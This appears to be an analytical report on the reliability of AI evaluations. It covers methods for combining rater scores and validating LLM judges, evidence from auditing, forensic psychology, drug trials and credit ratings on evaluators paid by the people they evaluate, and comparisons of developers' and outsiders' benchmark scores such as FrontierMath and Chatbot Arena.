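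Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla grade each answer in a set as pass or fail, and the estimates converge on the following values. Half the answers are acceptable. Ana and Ben each pass 95% of acceptable answers and 60% of unacceptable ones. Carla passes 90% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones. Ana and Ben then pass an answer that Carla fails.

| | If the answer is acceptable | If it is unacceptable |
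|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that Ana passes it | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance that Ben passes it | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chance that Carla fails it | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.162 |

The probability that the answer is acceptable is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.162), or about 0.22. Carla's rating outweighs the other two because those evaluators also pass most bad answers. STABLEVAL gives the answer a credit of 0.22, whereas a majority vote would give it full credit and Dawid and Skene's method, if used to choose a single label, would give it none.

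### How well STABLEVAL works

Bonagiri and colleagues wanted rankings of AI systems that change little when the raters change. They tested ranking methods by repeatedly removing some raters at random and ranking the systems again. On MT-Bench, where 65 people had compared answers from six models, the standard deviation of a model's rank was 0.259 places with majority voting, 0.223 with Dawid-Skene and 0.197 with STABLEVAL. With all the raters included, the three methods put the models in the same order.

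The raters had compared answers in pairs, and the researchers converted wins, ties and losses into "correct", "partial" and "incorrect". The same answer can win against one model's answer and lose to another's, so some of the disagreement in the converted data may come from which model's answer it was compared with.

The other tests give STABLEVAL less support. Two datasets included only two systems each, and every method always ranked them in the same order. On a set of 39 medical summaries with two raters, STABLEVAL was less stable than the other two methods (0.587 places, compared with 0.503 for both). In simulations that varied the number of labels per item, its stability matched Dawid-Skene's to three decimal places.

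Dawid-Skene also came closest to the true scores in every simulation. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the mean squared error was 0.0084 with majority voting, 0.0055 with STABLEVAL and 0.0035 with Dawid-Skene. With three labels per item, STABLEVAL had a larger error than majority voting (0.0057 against 0.0048), although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently improves on majority voting. The simulations are good evidence that modelling raters' errors helps when some raters are very unreliable. The evidence for choosing STABLEVAL over Dawid-Skene comes mainly from MT-Bench.

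Stability is also a limited goal. Ranking the systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

Dawid-Skene needs a lot of data because, on a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 separate probabilities for each rater's confusion matrix. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five numbers, one for how well a judge distinguishes good outputs from bad and four for how strictly the judge uses the scale. Ahn compared the methods on three benchmarks with panels of five LLM judges. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene's scores correlated less well with human ratings than a plain average did on all three benchmarks, but with the full datasets they correlated better. AGORA's scores correlated best throughout, but the advantage over the plain average was never more than 0.027, so a team with a small dataset would lose little by using the average.

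### The assumption of a true answer

These models all assume that every output has one true quality and that raters perceive it with independent errors. When raters share errors, the model may treat their agreement as evidence of reliability. In Kohli's study, Dawid-Skene labeled 70.7% of the sentence pairs correctly, slightly fewer than simple majority voting did. Ahn likewise warns that AGORA inherits any bias all the judges share.

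Differences in values are a harder problem, because the model cannot represent two correct standards. The psychiatrist known as rater C gave 92% of replies a 2 on boundaries. A confusion matrix would show this rater choosing 2 at almost every level of quality, so the model would give those scores almost no weight. If the scores reflected a serious view about what an AI owes its users, that view would largely disappear from the result. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that such models can obscure minority perspectives.

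The partial credit in STABLEVAL does not solve this. A credit of 0.22 means that, under the model's assumptions, the answer has a 22% chance of being acceptable, not that 22% of people would accept it.

### Checking an LLM judge when several answers are defensible

Teams usually validate an LLM judge by counting how often it matches a reference label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that a single rater may consider several labels reasonable for the same item. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. If raters must choose one label, the data do not show which others they would have accepted.

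When half the raters call a comment toxic and half do not, they may be divided, with each side rejecting the other's answer, or they may all find both answers reasonable and choose arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one answer per rater cannot distinguish these cases unless the task tells raters what to do when both labels apply, for example by offering a "maybe" option. They recommend asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, which lets a team compare the judge with people in several ways.

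| What each rater provides | What the team compares | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| One label | The most common label | How often the judge matches it |
| One label | The share of raters choosing each label | Distance between the judge's distribution and the raters' |
| All reasonable labels | The labels that enough raters accept | How often the judge's label is among them |
| All reasonable labels | The share of raters accepting each label | Average squared difference between the judge and the raters |

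Choosing between single labels and sets of labels can change which judge looks best. Across 11 rating tasks and nine language models, judges selected by single labels performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by sets of labels. In an earlier analysis of eight judges on a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh by single labels, but Mistral Small came first by sets of labels.

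However, the people in the toxicity data had each given only one label, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When this share was 20% or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched people's most often among the five judges in one analysis. At 30%, Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time and Claude 55%. Using the squared-difference measure to choose a judge also worked poorly when the assumed share was zero. It led to the selection of Mistral Small, whose decisions then matched people's only 6% of the time, compared with 61% for Claude. The study shows that single labels can hide which judge is best, but it doesn't establish which one was best at judging toxicity.

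Clearer instructions may be the cheapest remedy. In simulations, one rating per item on a task with a rule for ambiguous cases was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a task without such a rule.

An LLM judge's uncertainty is also worth keeping. A judge assigns a probability to every possible score, but teams usually record only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the mean of the distribution consistently worked better than the most likely score. Using the mean recovers information about one judge's uncertainty, which may differ from the range of opinion among people.

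### What an evaluation should publish

An evaluation should publish every rater's scores, with names removed if necessary. Readers can then combine the scores differently or check whether one rater accounts for most of the disagreement. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* makes this possible by reporting each rater's average and the agreement between pairs of raters. On the main outcome, one of the four raters averaged 2.47 and the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. The study used medians, which limit the influence of one unusually severe rater.

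An evaluation should report how much evaluators agreed before adjudication, since afterwards every item has one agreed label. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found no agreement statistics in most of the major papers on training models with human feedback. For a panel of LLM judges, Kohli recommends publishing the effective number of judges and treating results with caution if it is less than half the actual number.

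Finally, evaluators should test whether the ranking of systems stays the same when the raters change. With a small panel, they can leave out one rater at a time and report every change in the order. With a larger panel, they can draw random subsets of raters and report Kendall's tau between each new ranking and the original, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. If the decision depends on a pass mark, they should also report which systems each rater would have passed.

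Leaving raters out tests only how much the ranking depends on the people or models already on the panel. The ranking may stay the same after every removal and still change when an outside panel scores the same outputs.

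## Evidence from other fields on evaluators paid by those they evaluate

Combining scores cannot remove a bias that all the evaluators share, and they may share one because the same developer chose or paid them. To measure the developer's influence, a researcher would vary who hires the evaluator, keep everything else the same, and compare the verdicts with the truth. That last step is very hard for AI systems because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. It is easier in some older fields, where inspectors can take a second reading from the same chimney, two experts can score the same case file, and two agencies can rate the same bond.

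Commissioning an evaluation can bias its result in at least five ways. The evaluator may soften its findings in the hope of repeat business. The client may choose an evaluator it expects to be friendly. An evaluator who means to be fair may come to see the case from the client's side without noticing, which psychologists call allegiance. The client may publish only the favourable results. The client may also ask a question so narrow that even an honest answer is favourable. Each needs a different remedy. For example, paying evaluators from a central fund would not prevent the question from being too narrow.

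### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator. The system has safeguards on paper. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certification.

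Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. A random 233 of the plants moved to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the usual one. The new system had four parts:

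1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants under the usual system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

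Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent measurements in both groups. Their estimates imply the following figures for all pollutants combined.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to surprise checks | Gap |
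|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Honest error does not explain the gap between auditors' reports and the surprise checks under the usual system. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. In the surprise checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. The usual fee did not cover the cost of measuring, so some auditors had probably never taken the readings.

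These figures also imply that a favourable report under the usual system was weak evidence of compliance. If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, a reading they reported as within the limit would actually have been within it about 66% of the time under the usual system and 92% under the new one. Without any report, the estimate would have been 56%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. The plants' choice of lenient firms therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The new system also removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting overall, measured as the difference between each audit reading and its surprise check, but the estimate from comparing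 firms with themselves was smaller and not statistically significant.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few plants with extreme readings contributed a lot to the fall. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

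The experiment is strong evidence for the whole reform but not for any single part of it, such as central payment, because several things changed together. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since auditors' reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms reported more accurately on plants under the usual system after a recent surprise check on one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An unchecked auditor can keep the higher fee without measuring anything, and an auditor that needs plants to rehire it still gains from a reputation for leniency.

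### Psychologists hired by one side

In court records, forensic psychologists' scores appeared to favor the side that hired them. This could be because lawyers hire experts who already lean their way, or call only those whose findings help. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ruled out these explanations by assigning each expert to a side.

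In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 psychologists and psychiatrists took free training in two tests of how dangerous an offender is, and agreed in return to do some paid scoring a few weeks later. Of these, 108 returned. A lawyer briefed each of them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same files, which they believed were current cases. Only four guessed that the job was an experiment.

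One of the tests was the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits. On each of the three main cases, experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought the defence had. Across the two tests, the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs, compared with under 3% expected from ordinary measurement error.

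In research settings, two experts who score the same person on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) come within two points of each other 92% of the time. Such high agreement does not protect against bias when both experts work for the same client.

The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99R, whose structure reduced the bias but did not remove it. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* describes this test as more structured and less dependent on judgement.

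The experiment separates the effect of working for a side from the effect of choosing an expert. It shows less clearly why the side mattered. Some experts may have hoped for more work, and the lawyer's briefing gave the two groups different information. The best evidence that the bias was unconscious is what the experts told the researchers afterwards. They agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but as Murrie told PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts*, "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". An evaluator's sincere assurance that the client had no influence is therefore poor evidence that this is true.

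Later experiments have found weaker effects. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students each assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse for either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those hired by the defence found the allegation least credible on average, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The groups did differ in the evidence they considered most important, with those hired by the defence relying more on evidence against the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer. A structured method for weighing rival explanations had no significant effect on either result.

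The study had fewer participants than its original plan required, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. It also describes two earlier experiments that used the same letters from lawyers. Only one of the experiments produced allegiance, so the effect evidently depends on the circumstances. Allegiance can also influence which evidence an evaluator chooses, even when the final score looks fair.

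A client may also get a sympathetic evaluator without looking for one, because evaluators' views may affect which clients they agree to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists which side they would work for in a death penalty case. Most (140) would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for anyone. The survey measured only willingness to take cases, so it doesn't show whether these attitudes would affect the psychologists' scores.

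### Drug studies paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has by far the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

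The review reports its results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that such results were 1.27 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies. For example, if 60 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, industry against other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
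|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment), and the review found no difference in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected which outcomes to report. A reader who checked only these usual points of method would have missed whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

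A sponsor may influence the result through its choice of research question. A company can test its drug against a placebo when doctors would rather know whether it beats the best existing treatment. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), the reviewers mention the framing of questions and the design of studies among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome. Companies may also leave whole trials unpublished, which a check for missing outcomes within published trials would not detect.

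Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and companies have good reason to fund products they expect to work, which could also explain the favorable results of sponsored trials. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive", but the review rates the quality of its evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The mismatch between results and conclusions is the hardest finding to explain without bias, because a better drug would improve both and would give authors no reason to claim more than their results support. However, that finding rests on only six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1.

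### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four years between the two changes to study how the source of payment affects ratings.

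Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. They estimate that this rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.10 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

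Both agencies rated the same bonds, so an improvement in the economy or in the bonds cannot explain the convergence, though a simultaneous change in Moody's standards could. The rise was also limited to bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or bonds whose issuers had weaker credit and so had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that S&P was responding to its clients' interests.

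*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers a more favourable interpretation. A company may give more confidential information to an agency it pays, because the two have a contract. Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers began to predict default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this interpretation, S&P's higher ratings were better informed.

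Both explanations may be right. Confidential information could help an agency tell strong borrowers from weak ones, even if the wish to keep clients raised its ratings overall. A lenient rater can similarly rank outputs correctly and still pass too many of them. Better information could explain why the rise was concentrated among weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside. It less obviously explains why the rise was also concentrated among bonds that brought higher fees.

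*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. This suggests that the agency was lenient with them, since they should have defaulted less often if their ratings were better only because the agency knew them better. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

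Having investors pay for credit ratings does not guarantee neutrality either. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) provides preliminary evidence that ratings can be biased towards what the paying investor wants. The bias was smaller when the company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

### Which design isolates which mechanism

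Of the five mechanisms, the experiments come closest to isolating allegiance. The others remain mixed with something else.

| Mechanism | Closest evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of repeat business | Gujarat firms reported differently under the two systems, and S&P raised ratings where fees were higher | Surprise checks and accuracy bonuses in Gujarat, better information at S&P |
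| Choice of a friendly evaluator | Neal's survey on death penalty cases | Willingness to take a case may not affect the verdict |
| Unconscious allegiance | Forensic experts scored the same files differently for different sides | Hope of more work, one-sided briefing |
| Selective publication | Sponsored drug studies had more favourable results | Better products, narrow questions |
| Narrow question | Sponsored drug studies had more favourable results despite sound methods | Better products, unpublished trials |

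Disclosure in Gujarat may also have been selective. About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or claimed to be exempt. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that the plants that did not file under the usual system included especially dirty ones.

To test properly for selective publication, researchers would need a register that listed every commissioned evaluation before its results were known, so that they could see which ones were never published. To test for narrow questions, they could let some evaluators choose what to examine, give others the client's brief, and compare what they found.

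### How far the evidence applies to AI

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of bias in AI evaluation than to its size. In all four fields, results shifted in the client's favour, even though the evaluators ranged from poorly paid pollution auditors to experienced clinicians. But Gujarat was an extreme case, in which clients paid less than an honest audit cost. An AI evaluator that publishes its tests and examples of the model's answers would also find it much harder to invent results.

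Reputation may restrain AI evaluators more than it restrained the auditors in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues expect it to work better where a few firms dominate a market, and they cite some evidence that even there, auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees. They also warn that reporting in very concentrated US markets has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight. The organisations that test leading AI models are few and well known, so a serious error, if discovered, could damage them for years.

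Once a model is on sale, outsiders can run their own tests on it, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. These tests make an inaccurate evaluation more likely to be exposed. If an evaluator reported that a model was weak and customers then found it easy to misuse, the evaluator would look careless. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on a version without safeguards, or check a claim about the systems a company uses internally. The risk of exposure therefore restrains evaluators least where they had the most privileged access, as in an embedded assessment.

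If the difference between the two psychological tests is a guide, allegiance probably affects the result of an automatic test with a fixed pass mark less than it affects a review of whether a developer's safety case is convincing. The developer may still influence the result of a fixed test by choosing which test to run.

AI evaluators depend on far fewer clients than most auditors do. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one plant could look for another among hundreds. An organisation that specialises in evaluating the most advanced models has only a handful of possible clients, and could lose a large part of its work by offending one of them. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of this small group of companies.

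AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposed licensing schemes because developers would typically still select and pay the organisations that certify them. In Gujarat, the researchers could stop the plants from selecting and paying their auditors because the law already required an audit. An AI developer may still be able to refuse evaluators access, so proposals to assign evaluators centrally would also need to require developers to grant access.

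Cutting ties to the developer could also make an evaluation worse. If Bonsall is right that bond issuers reveal more to the rating agencies they pay, an unbiased AI evaluator that nobody at the developer trusts may never hear about a model's most worrying behaviour.

Evaluators without commercial ties also have leanings, as the psychologists who would work only for the defence did. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that industry money is different because it amplifies a single set of interests across many researchers. Averaging evaluators' judgements partly cancels their differing personal leanings, as it does independent errors, but it doesn't cancel a bias they share towards the same client.

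In a commissioned AI evaluation, an unfavourable finding deserves more weight than a favourable one from the same evaluator, because any pressure on the evaluator probably favoured a good result. A favourable finding is more convincing if outsiders could have repeated the test and the evaluator had the right to publish a bad result.

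## Cases where developers and outsiders scored the same AI system

A developer can report 25% on a test where an outsider measures 10% without having cheated, because the two rarely test under the same conditions. The developer may have used a different version of the model, let it compute for longer, or given it better tools or a more detailed prompt. It may also have used other questions from the same benchmark, or another rule for scoring unfinished answers. The forensic psychologists all scored the same case files, but with published AI scores, someone has to check all these differences before treating a gap as evidence of bias.

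### How far scores move when the evaluator stays the same

Some outside evaluators have reported very different scores for what looked like the same model. In December 2024, the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on abstract puzzles. The preview scored 76% within the test's computing limits and 88% without them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, with less computing power available. It had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on 75% of the benchmark's dataset. ARC Prize ran the tests both times, but nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the change in scores.

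Scoring rules can matter as much. At the high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. If ARC Prize had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%. It published neither figure on its leaderboard, because the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier.

Extra attempts and money also raise scores. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 unsolved mathematics problems in Epoch's official run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per problem. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five. The official run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Epoch kept the official score at two, but a developer running its own tests could truthfully have reported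 five.

Epoch found that results varied most with the choice of the service that hosts a model, more than with prompt wording or testing software, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of them. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned these problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

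Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not explain the ownership and access until January 2025, after criticism on the forum LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch accepts that it should have done so more systematically.

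OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2% for existing models, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. Nobody outside the company had checked the figure. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed it was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test with the withheld solutions.

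Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025) reports that Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's test, published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, days after o3's public release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap between the two results: OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), allowed more computing, or used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. OpenAI explained the gap as it did to ARC Prize, saying that the released o3 was a different model with less computing power.

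The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means o3 solved about 45. If Epoch later kept all 180 in the benchmark, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the added problems would still have scored between 12% and 16% on Epoch's 290. The exact score depends on how many of the 45 were among ten problems that Epoch had made public and left out of its test. Chance could explain some of the remaining difference from 10%, but this range rests on the extreme assumption that o3 could solve none of the new problems.

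The most likely explanation is that OpenAI tested a stronger model with more computing power. When OpenAI announced the score, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it came from aggressive computing settings. ARC Prize also found a larger drop between the preview and the released o3, on a benchmark that OpenAI did not commission. So the 25% was probably an honest measurement of a system that customers never received, which made it a poor guide to the product. OpenAI's undisclosed control over the benchmark also gave people good reason to suspect that the score was dishonest.

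### Whether access helped OpenAI's models

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. But a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many experimental versions of a model and continuing with whichever scores best. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath.

Epoch checks for an unfair advantage by comparing problems whose solutions OpenAI has with problems whose solutions it lacks. The benchmark has three easier tiers and a fourth of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

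| | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. The ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with either no advantage or a large one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, including five withheld from OpenAI. There is no sign that having the Tier 4 solutions helped.

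The withheld problems may be easier or harder than the others. Epoch could correct for this by running other developers' models on both sets and checking whether OpenAI's models favor the problems OpenAI has seen by a wider margin. That comparison would still miss an advantage gained by choosing between experimental versions of a model, since a better choice could raise scores on both sets.

### Where FrontierMath stands now

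In November 2025 Epoch allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they were increasingly running out. It made a much larger change in June 2026, when it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 after an audit. Together these made up 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar. Both of o3's scores therefore came from a benchmark that probably marked some correct answers wrong, and neither is much evidence of how good o3 was at mathematics.

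OpenAI funded the benchmark, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the new version when Epoch released it, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100% on Tier 4 in Epoch's test, as listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish the best models.

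OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the data audit among Epoch's 2026 engagements with OpenAI, alongside past or current work with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Most of Epoch's money comes from donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving, gave $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has committed to disclosing industry sponsorship and data access, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. An auditor would have to examine such holdings as a possible self-interest threat.

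At least one paid evaluation produced a result that the client can't have wanted. xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 without a confidentiality agreement, and Epoch reported a score of 2% on Tier 4. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked such cases as wrong, although it could easily have defended a more lenient rule.

Epoch has changed the terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, which it owns outright. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers, although OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Open sale removes the contractual exclusivity, but rivals that don't buy access are no better off than before. Epoch has also begun to audit other benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), so its ties to developers now matter for those audits as well as for its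 own scores.

### Developers' scores on a public benchmark

FrontierMath attracted attention because the gap was so wide, so it is a bad basis for guessing how often developers overstate their results. Comparing many developers on one test is better. Epoch AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested itself and compared the published score with its own. The table omits Mistral's model because Epoch AI had to use an outside score that the company had endorsed.

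| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 points |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. The data rule out anything like the o3 gap for these models but are weaker evidence against a small bias. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so a developer's score would have to differ by about four to six points to be statistically significant. Six of the seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch measured, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points.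 Seven models are too few to tell whether this pattern is more than chance.

GPQA also gives developers little freedom in how they run the test, because the questions are public and the format is standard. Developers have far more freedom when they test an agent with their own tools or choose which benchmarks to announce. Comparing their published scores with outsiders' scores cannot reveal weak results that they left out.

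### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators collect the visitors' votes, so a developer cannot inflate its score in the usual way, but it could enter several unreleased models and publish only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of developers were doing this, and identified 27 private models that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

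Selecting the version with the best score can by itself bias that score upwards, because every score contains some luck. Suppose that 27 versions of a model are equally good and that luck in the votes has a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average, even if every vote is genuine. If the versions differ in quality, the developer also learns which one Arena visitors like best. That version may be a real improvement, but visitors could also prefer it for its friendlier tone or longer answers.

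The same few developers also received most of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The researchers also trained a model on different data mixtures and found that increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an essay on private evaluators, gives Google's Gemma as an example of a model whose developer trained it on Arena conversations.

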